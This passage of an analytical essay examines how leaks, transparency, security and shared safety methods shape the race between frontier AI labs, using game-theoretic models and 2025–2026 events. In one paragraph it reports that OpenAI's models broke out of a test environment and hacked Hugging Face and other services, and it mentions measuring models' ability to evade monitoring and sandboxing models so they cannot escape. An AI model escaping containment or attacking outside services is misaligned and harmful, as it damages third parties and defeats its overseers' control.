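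Gan's model also assumes that the labs fear a catastrophe equally. If they don't, and all findings are public, the least worried lab determines how fast capabilities advance for everyone. With Gan's figures, a lab that thought the danger was an eleventh of its true size would keep contributing to the shared frontier until capability research averaged 3.1 percent of the labs' compute, even if the other two labs stopped theirs. The chance of catastrophe would then be 33 percent rather than 6 percent.

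Bostrom thinks openness can also help. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. A general norm of openness might reduce spending on research by making ideas less profitable, but it would also save labs from duplicating one another's work, so its overall effect on speed is unclear. Openness is less risky early on, because whatever a lab releases years before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

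Like openness, a leak gives a rival knowledge, but it doesn't promise the rival a share of the profits, so it does little to reassure a lab that fears losing. But leakage may be harder to reverse than openness. Bostrom notes that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment to share if a lab can drop it later. Rivals know that a Californian lab can stop publishing whenever it likes but can't stop its researchers from leaving.

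### Late, partial and one-way leaks

Gan lists several ways real publication falls short of the ideal. Labs that publish after a delay keep a head start until then, which brings back part of the contest. They can get ahead through private research. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Leaks have the same problems, usually to a greater degree, and may reach only one competitor.

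A late leak can still reduce the reward for getting far ahead. With Gan's figures, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. If leaks made it impossible to stay more than three months ahead, the leader's chance would be at most about 39 percent. But it would still have good reason to compete for those three months, because each month of lead would improve its chance as much as before.

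A lab could then face strong pressure from both directions. It could keep a discovery secret long enough to make a product and profit from it, so it would still hurry to find the next one. Its rivals would also follow too closely for it to spend an extra six months on safety. OpenAI's o1, with its ten months of secrecy and quick imitators, comes fairly close to this.

Economic growth theory gives some support to the worry that a little leakage makes competition fiercer. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can compete for the lead. Firms that are level have a strong incentive to innovate, since even a small step puts them ahead of a rival with the same technology. In the model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because it makes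 firms level more often. Too much imitation slows growth, because a firm that expects others to copy it immediately has little reason to innovate.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's duopoly also progresses fastest when half of the research leaks, but for a different reason. Its firms try less hard as leakage rises, and progress speeds up only because each firm can use more of the other's work. In Aghion and colleagues' model, some imitation leads firms to try harder. Gan's calculations look more like the duopoly. When a head start matters half as much, racing labs cut capability research from 50 percent of their compute to 8. That calculation, though, leaves out the help that a leak gives to followers and any new competitors it creates.

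When secrets last about as long as a generation of models, partial leakage probably increases the pressure to cut corners, because rivals stay close and being first still brings an advantage. If secrets last much longer, a leader can build up enough of a lead to have time to be careful. If they last only days and leak between all the labs, there is little to gain by being first. The pressure is also likely to rise if leaks run one way, because they help the recipient compete without giving it reason to expect its own discoveries to leak.

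AI companies kept raising their investment in 2026, even though knowledge passes fairly freely between them. They might have invested even more if they could keep everything secret, and part of the money buys chips for serving customers, so the increase doesn't refute the idea that leakage weakens the reason to race. Leakage may also have encouraged some of the spending. Bostrom points out that a firm can profit from an idea everyone knows if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to extract its own hard-to-reach ore still gains when other companies copy the technique.

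For an AI lab, chips are the equivalent of the ore. If a more efficient training method leaks, every lab can do more with its chips, and the lab with the most chips may well gain the most. A lab that expects its methods to leak therefore has a reason to spend on computing power, which rivals can't get by hiring its staff. Leakage could weaken the race for secret methods but strengthen the race for chips. A lab that has committed billions of dollars to chips also needs revenue soon, so it has another reason to release its next model quickly.

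## What labs know about each other's progress

A lab can learn from a leak how good a rival's unreleased model is without learning how the rival built it. This doesn't help the lab catch up much faster, but it can change how hard the lab races. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

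### When more knowledge means more risk

The formula s = Δ/e, in which a leader takes only the precautions its lead allows, applies when every lab knows every other lab's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each lab knows only its own capability, and when no lab knows even that. The table shows their results for two labs with an enmity of 0.8, where full precautions again delay a lab by 15 months. The range is the largest possible difference between the labs' capabilities, x is the winner's capability, and μ is the highest capability a lab can have.

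| What labs know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, 9-month range | 24-month range | 48-month range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/2e | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | x/(1 + e) | 78% | 41% | 11% |
| Everybody's | Δ/e | 75% | 42% | 23% |

Racing is safest when labs don't know anyone's progress, including their own. A lab that can't tell whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, and cutting them might ruin the win. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now test their own models constantly, so the realistic choice is between labs knowing only their own progress and labs also knowing their rivals' progress.

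Keeping capabilities private is safer when the range is wide. With a 48-month range, a leader that knows its rival's capability cuts corners if its lead is under 12 months, which happens 44 percent of the time. A lab that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is in the bottom 27 months of the range. The winner is in that part of the range only when both labs are, which happens 32 percent of the time. When the range is narrow and enmity is below its maximum, public knowledge can be slightly safer, as the nine-month column shows.

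### Why luck changes the answer

In Armstrong's model, the lab with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) add an element of chance. In their model, a lab's log odds of winning equal its lead in performance multiplied by m, the decisiveness of the race. Performance is capability minus precautions. Armstrong's model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

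If two labs know that they are equally far along, the safety level of each in the model is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. On the 15-month scale, m is about 1.2 if a one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 50 percent to 52 percent, and about 33 if it raises the chance to 90 percent. With an enmity of 0.8, the two labs would take every precaution if m were 1.2, but only 8 percent of them if m were 33.

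In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. At an m of 6, a one-month lead would give a lab a 60 percent chance of winning, and a six-month lead 92 percent. Public knowledge makes labs compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they turn out to be close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive.

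The American and Soviet satellite programmes were nearly level. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority, partly because the United States underestimated Soviet progress. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed his mind, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use long-range missiles as their example of a race between rivals who were far apart, or at least seemed to be. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its 40, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues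 argue that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the race. That seems right, though the figures would have worked by showing the Americans that they weren't behind, whereas in the model a true laggard learns that it can't win.

The leading AI labs are close in capability by most measures. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index of model capability for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the longest lead since then, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Because the labs are so close, public knowledge of their progress would add to the danger if getting ahead could give one of them a decisive advantage. So far, no lead appears to have done that.

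Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter more as the remaining steps in a race become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one first. A lab that expects its next model to do much of the lab's research has a similar reason to think that a small lead will matter.

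### Racing in secret

Two labs that agree to slow down each need to know whether the other is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh studied this by adding a lag to their model of two firms that can keep each other from advancing faster than safety knowledge. Each firm slows down because its rival would otherwise start racing, but the rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of L. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of racing speed. If L is ten months and g is one half, the lead equals five months of progress at racing speed.

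When firms learn of each other's progress only after a lag, whether they can keep to a safe pace depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, they can't keep to a safe pace, however short the lag. If the danger is high enough, they can, however long the lag, because racing isn't worth the risk even when it goes undetected. In between, they can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is no longer than a cutoff.

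The cutoff is very sensitive to the danger. Suppose that a firm racing against a standing rival would double its profits every six months, and keep the other figures from Fudenberg and Koh's earlier example, but with a constant hazard once capability exceeds safety knowledge. Their formula then gives these cutoffs:

| Chance of disaster per month | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
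| 3.5% | 1.5 months |
| 4.3% | 4.6 months |
| 5.2% | 10.5 months |

The firms in this example discount future profits by about 17 percent a month, far more than a real company would, so the exact number of months means little. But in the example, delays as long as those before OpenAI released GPT-4 (about seven months) and o1 (ten months) would rule out pacing in all but the most dangerous case.

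Another assumption in the model is that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Real labs use unreleased systems in their own research, which makes secret racing more attractive, but those systems can also cause harm, which makes it less attractive.

Leaks can shorten the lag before a lab learns of a rival's progress, as when an employee tells a friend at another lab about a much stronger internal model. A lab that expects such talk has less to gain by racing in secret. But gossip is a poor way to monitor an agreement, because the listener can't check it and silence doesn't prove that a lab has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an outside evaluator who works inside the lab, such as METR, an independent group that tests frontier models. Even perfect transparency wouldn't guarantee restraint, because in their model both firms racing remains an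 equilibrium whatever the lag.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI began publishing figures that labs normally guard closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that labs agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and don't cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

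Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, showed how much an outsider could learn from them. Across 13 models, the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. After seeing the chart, a rival that had assumed the old rate would have good reason to hurry, or to take a shared limit more seriously.

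Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea a week later. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded the limit. Without a way to check compliance, the proposal doesn't solve Fudenberg and Koh's problem of secret racing.

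On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI's chart had also included an unreleased model, so anyone judging either lab by its public products would have underestimated its progress.

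Kaplan welcomed shared measures but had three objections to basing a limit on pretraining scores alone. The scores don't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. A lab can change its scores by changing its training or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The most serious objection to using pretraining scores to detect secret advances is that they can miss gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but GPT-4o got 127 on a broader capability index and o1 got 142.5. If OpenAI had published only its pretraining scores during the ten months when it kept o1 secret, competitors would have seen no sign of the advance. GPT-4.5 had a much better pretraining score than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

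Comparing labs is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Each lab also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two labs' curves fall but can't tell which lab is ahead. This makes the figures less useful for setting a common limit, and it also means they might cause less alarm between close rivals.

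### Showing position but not method

An unreleased model's score on a test that all labs share shows how far along a lab is while revealing the least about its methods. Rivals learn that a level of performance is reachable, which may encourage them, but not how to reach it. Kaplan would track several measures of what a model can do or what effect it has, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

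Pretraining curves reveal more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read OpenAI's scores as evidence that more pretraining still improves models, which would help a competitor decide how to use its chips. Figures for computing power reveal more about a lab's methods when published alongside capability scores, because together they show how efficient its training is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train. A rival that needed many more operations for a similar model would learn that its training was less efficient, but not why.

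An outside evaluator can see sensitive evidence and publish only the conclusion, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still say which findings depended on the missing evidence. A rival reading the assessment has to trust METR's judgement, which is a weakness if the rival is deciding whether to slow down.

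An agreement to slow down could work with even less information. An evaluator could report only whether a lab had crossed an agreed limit, so labs wouldn't have to exchange detailed figures, which antitrust law may restrict. Labs would find out if a rival secretly passed the limit, but two close rivals wouldn't learn exactly how close they were. In Armstrong's model, knowing this leads them to cut corners.

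## Whether leaks lead labs to invest in security

A lab can publish its test scores and still keep its methods secret, but secrecy costs money and slows its research. Leaks might persuade labs to accept this, and the lead they protected might then give them more time for safety. Labs have clearly tightened security since 2024, but whether leaks were the reason is less clear, and there is hardly any evidence that better security made a lab more careful.

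### Why a lab may spend too little

When a secret leaks, the lab loses part of its lead, but other people bear much of the remaining harm. A thief may release a dangerous model without safeguards, or the race may become closer and more reckless. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and makes a serious theft ten percentage points less likely. If the theft would cost the lab $200 million and everyone else $1 billion, the measure saves the lab $20 million on average and society as a whole $120 million. The lab won't buy it because the price exceeds the lab's own savings, even though society would save more than twice the price.

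Most secrets can also leak by several routes. If each of three independent routes has a 30 percent chance of leaking a method in a given year, the method has a 66 percent chance of leaking. Closing one route lowers that to 51 percent, closing two lowers it to 30 percent, and closing all three lowers it to zero. Closing the first route reduces the risk least, so a lab that doesn't expect to close all three may reasonably decide not to close any.

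Security also slows the lab that adopts it. If it slowed the leader's research by a tenth, Gan's formula implies that security would have to cut diffusion to the follower by roughly 7 percent to keep the catch-up time at 12 months in the long run. Against the stronger follower considered earlier, it would have to cut diffusion by about 16 percent. If leaks made up a fifth of all diffusion, security would have to stop about a third of them in the first case and about four-fifths in the second. A third lab that hadn't slowed down would still gain on the leader.

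### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what it would take to protect algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They list 44 ways of stealing an insight, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, such as bribery or planting a job candidate
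- getting at data or networks, for instance by eavesdropping
- physical break-ins
- attacks through suppliers

The experts worried most about spying through human sources. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the lab's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The study defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

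| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget | Some effects on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur working for days | $1,000 | Very few |
| 2 | One professional working for weeks | $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or an insider | $1 million | No personal devices or removable drives, and software watches for unusual behaviour |
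| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | $10 million | Two people must approve access to the most sensitive insights, and staff report relationships and follow strict travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with a state's help | $1 billion | No remote work on insights, limits on travel, and possibly living on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice. Level 3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Level 4 also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. Assistants inside the lab are a risk too, because one with broad access to the code might show employees information from projects they aren't cleared for.

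The study illustrates compartmentalisation with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how well a secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the researcher's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, each project has a codename, and the summary passes through a logged channel that alerts security to unusual transfers. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on removable media that two people must handle together.

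Protecting model weights requires far fewer restrictions on staff than protecting insights, because a lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off laptops. Insights are also in code, messages, slides and people's heads, so protecting them means restricting everyday work. A lab could reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

Companies might not be able to reach levels 4 and 5 without government help. Level 5 calls for staff with security clearances or equivalent vetting, and for buildings that meet intelligence agencies' standards and can take years to construct. Toner told the Senate that state employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff as intensively as a serious effort against insider threats would require.

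Experts in the study agreed that strict security has substantial drawbacks but disagreed about whether the benefits outweigh them. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so they were probably better at judging attacks than at judging how much strict security harms research.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier labs at roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale, which isn't enough to stop a capable state. That rating may be too high, given that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

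### What OpenAI changed, and when

Labs don't routinely publish their security budgets, so the evidence is mostly which security measures they adopted and when. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only staff cleared for a project could get information about it, a practice OpenAI called tenting. Some of its laboratories required fingerprint scans, and internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved a connection.

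OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to people close to the company cited in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI denied responding to a specific incident and described the changes as part of a broader investment in security.

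DeepSeek's model can't explain the earliest measures. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024, and it was restricting access to o1 before it released that model in September. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages might explain these steps, but so might the value of o1 or official warnings about Chinese espionage.

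The later acceleration looks more like a response, but the measures don't fit the alleged leak well. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which fingerprint scanners and tents do nothing to prevent. DeepSeek's success may instead have convinced OpenAI that its other secrets were worth more than it had thought.

Labs also tighten security for reasons unrelated to leaks. Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it did this because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons.

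The clearest case of a lab changing course after an incident came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and announced new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This incident wasn't a leak either, and OpenAI has announced nothing comparable after a theft of its secrets.

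### Defences against distillation

Of the ways knowledge leaks, labs have responded most clearly to distillation. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid interface, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that the company had built software to recognise distillation and groups of coordinated accounts, and had tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that distillers often abused. It was also sharing warning signs with other labs and cloud companies, and was still developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful as training data.

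By October some of those safeguards were in use. They mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which distillers want most because it is more useful for training than a summary. The Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives results from Anthropic's tests. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

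Distillers had been editing the conversation history that Claude sees in order to extract its reasoning. Anthropic stopped this on its newest models for accounts created after August 31. A classifier blocks other tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Since September 24 the company has charged for blocked requests.

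Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. That is the strongest public evidence that a lab's response to leakage worked, but it doesn't mean that distillers lost the same share of the benefit. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the figure counts only extracted reasoning, and a model trained on summaries still did fairly well. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect.

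Distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that can't query Claude directly may still be able to buy records of other people's conversations with it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to block.

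Distillers are also paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, and warned that distillers will move to less protected models if other companies don't build defences too. Anthropic still acted, so labs evidently don't always follow the incentive to underinvest. But distillation directly helps Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has more reason to act than it would if only the public were at risk.

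Anthropic has also tried to stop competitors from using Claude to develop their own models. In June 2026 it announced safeguards that would make Fable 5 less helpful for such work without telling the user, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users flagged by mistake will get worse help and may never find out why.

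*America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in April 2026. Two weeks later, Toner said that company lawyers were advising the labs to limit such cooperation in case it broke antitrust law. Toner asked the Justice Department to make clear that the labs may coordinate their defences.

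### What the US government has done

The fullest official response so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. It accuses six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It recommends, but does not require, that labs improve detection, share intelligence, and subtly degrade their models' answers to suspected distillers.

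The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, whereas Toner thought it probably wasn't even the main reason they keep up. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, not from how much distillation improved the resulting models. Their advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

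Congress has been slower. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the government write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A separate House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not yet passed as of mid-November.

### The argument for a protected lead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument that strict security would also make AI safer. He expected American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their algorithmic secrets, which he thought could be worth as much as having ten times the computing power, or more. But he thought the labs' security was so poor that they would leak crucial breakthroughs within one or two years. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time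 to make superintelligent AI safe, but a lead of only a month or two would force it to race with no time to spare.

Aschenbrenner recognised that security could slow a lab by perhaps a tenth and that no lab would want to accept this alone. But he thought the country would be better off if every lab did, and that labs would need the government's help to keep out a determined foreign state. Hansen (2026) makes a similar argument for the House bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, saying that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely.

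On most tests, the gap has turned out to be months, not years. The secrets may have leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared, or they may never have been enough to give a lead of years. Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters more than technique, which supports the second explanation, except perhaps for reasoning models.

Theory gives some support to the idea that a lab with a longer lead will be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead over its closest rival allows. But OpenAI's closest rivals are other American labs, so keeping secrets from China wouldn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another. For the labs to use a national lead to improve safety, they would have to agree to slow down, or the government would have to make them.

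### Spending the lead on speed

A lab could also use a protected lead to get further ahead. The little evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI gave testers far longer with GPT-4, which went on to lead the field, than it gave some testers of o3, which had much closer competitors. This fits the idea that a lead gives a lab more time for safety, but it's only one company, and the shorter tests could have other causes.

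Anthropic has promised to delay development if two conditions are met, one of which is that it is ahead. Better security would help it stay ahead, but Anthropic itself would judge whether both conditions are met.

Economic evidence gives some reason for doubt. The high-tech firms in Png's study responded to better protection by putting slightly more effort into making new discoveries, and labs might do the same. But none of those firms faced a risk of catastrophe, so the study doesn't show how a lab would divide its time between speed and safety.

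### Secrecy and suspicion

Tight security makes it harder for rivals to tell whether a lab is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay in finding this out can make it impossible for labs to keep to a safe pace. Dividing a lab's work into compartments would lengthen the delay by stopping gossip. An outside evaluator could make up for this, but level 5 security rules would make it difficult for the evaluator to visit.

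Distrust between the United States and China seems to be growing. Martindale reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China has reportedly advised its AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States, and DeepSeek has reportedly taken its employees' passports, according to The Decoder. Each side may see its own measures as defensive and the other's as hostile. But the two countries distrusted each other long before labs tightened security, so these reports don't show that secrecy made the distrust worse.

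### Competing for the same people

Security can also take time away from safety work. People at OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that tenting had made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one of them said, though access apparently became less rigid over time. Slower development isn't necessarily bad for safety, but tents can keep safety researchers from learning how a model was trained, which they need to know for their work.

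Toner warned that detecting distillation could take resources away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks that use American models. The same engineers may be able to do either job. Labs don't publish how these engineers divide their time, so outsiders can't tell how often detecting distillation has this effect.

Some security work is also safety work. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI halted some internal activities involving a new model in August 2026 because of the possible cyber threat from the model. Isolating a model's test environment from the internet makes it harder for the model to escape or for a thief to reach it. Monitoring built to catch an employee copying files may also catch an AI agent doing it. Travel restrictions and soundproof meeting rooms don't have this added safety benefit, so a lab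 that wants its security budget to help with safety should start with the systems that run its models.

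## How safety knowledge spreads between labs

When a safety method leaks, caution becomes cheaper for the lab that receives it, but labs have less reason to develop the next one.

### Who pays for a method everyone can copy

Suppose a method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model would cost $30 million to develop, and three labs could use it. Its developer would gain $40 million of business from cautious customers if it kept the method secret, but only $10 million if its rivals had it too. Each lab that used the method would also save every lab $5 million by making accidents less likely, since an accident at one lab would lead to public anger and new rules that affect them all.

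A lab that can keep the method secret would gain $45 million, so it goes ahead with the project. If the method is sure to leak to both rivals, the lab would gain only $25 million, so it drops the project, even though fewer accidents would have saved the three labs $45 million in total.

The incentive reverses for a method that wins no customers but does more to prevent shared disasters. If each lab that uses the method saves every lab $15 million, it is worth $15 million to its developer when kept secret and $45 million when three labs use it, so the developer would want to give it away. But each lab would prefer that a rival pay to develop it.

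A cheaper safety method also changes the race itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader three months ahead took 25 percent of the possible precautions when full precautions cost 15 months. Suppose a new method halves that delay. Reworking the model with the same enmity of 0.8 gives these results, which aren't in the paper:

| Who has the method | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Neither lab | 25% |
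| Only the leader | 67% |
| Both labs | 50% |
| Only the runner-up | 22% |

When a safety method leaks from the leader to the runner-up, the leader's safety falls from 67 to 50 percent, because the runner-up can now overtake without giving up as many precautions. Safety is still twice as high when both labs have the method as when neither does. The case for spreading the method is stronger than the model implies, because the runner-up always loses in the model. If the runner-up could win by luck, its precautions would matter too.

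Competitors in the American nuclear industry deliberately share safety knowledge. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts, plant owners realised after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that they shared a reputation. They set up an institute that inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. However, it took a serious accident to get the owners started, and most of them had local monopolies at the time, so they lost few customers by helping one another.

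### How two methods travelled

Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of RLHF together in 2017. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on using RLHF to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Anthropic therefore got the method both from published research and from founders who already knew it.

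In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A model also replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful. About two years later OpenAI published deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to work through the text of OpenAI's safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's paper compares the method with Anthropic's, so its researchers knew the earlier work. They may have been able to develop their method without it, since using written rules is a fairly obvious idea.

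Labs have also tried sharing safety knowledge through joint work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they tested only models already on the market, and suggests this may be because they feared regulators.

Publication probably looks more important in this history than it was, because conversations, unlike papers, aren't dated. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from about mid-2025, said safety breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

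### Safety methods that sell

RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capability research. People still disagree about whether RLHF made AI safer overall, so classifying it as safety research doesn't settle whether a leak would be good.

How much a leak hurts a developer depends on what a rival could do with the method. A technique that stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. If the technique leaks, the rival's product improves and the developer's lead shrinks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that labs still have good commercial reasons to develop such techniques. A method that only prevents rare catastrophes gives a rival little commercial help, so its developer loses little if it leaks. But customers also give the developer little reason to fund it.

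In a survey of machine learning experts, about 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. That share didn't change when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, but fewer people chose "much more". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes this as a sign that labs particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The evidence is thin because the survey measured what experts wanted, not what labs spent.

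Some research is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, even for the people doing it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help developers detect deception, but it may also show them how to make the model more efficient. A lab might reasonably hesitate to publish such findings, or might use the concern about capabilities as an excuse to withhold them.

### What labs keep to themselves

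Labs don't publish all of their safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had published most of its research on extinction-level risks, though colleagues might have had a different experience. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks.

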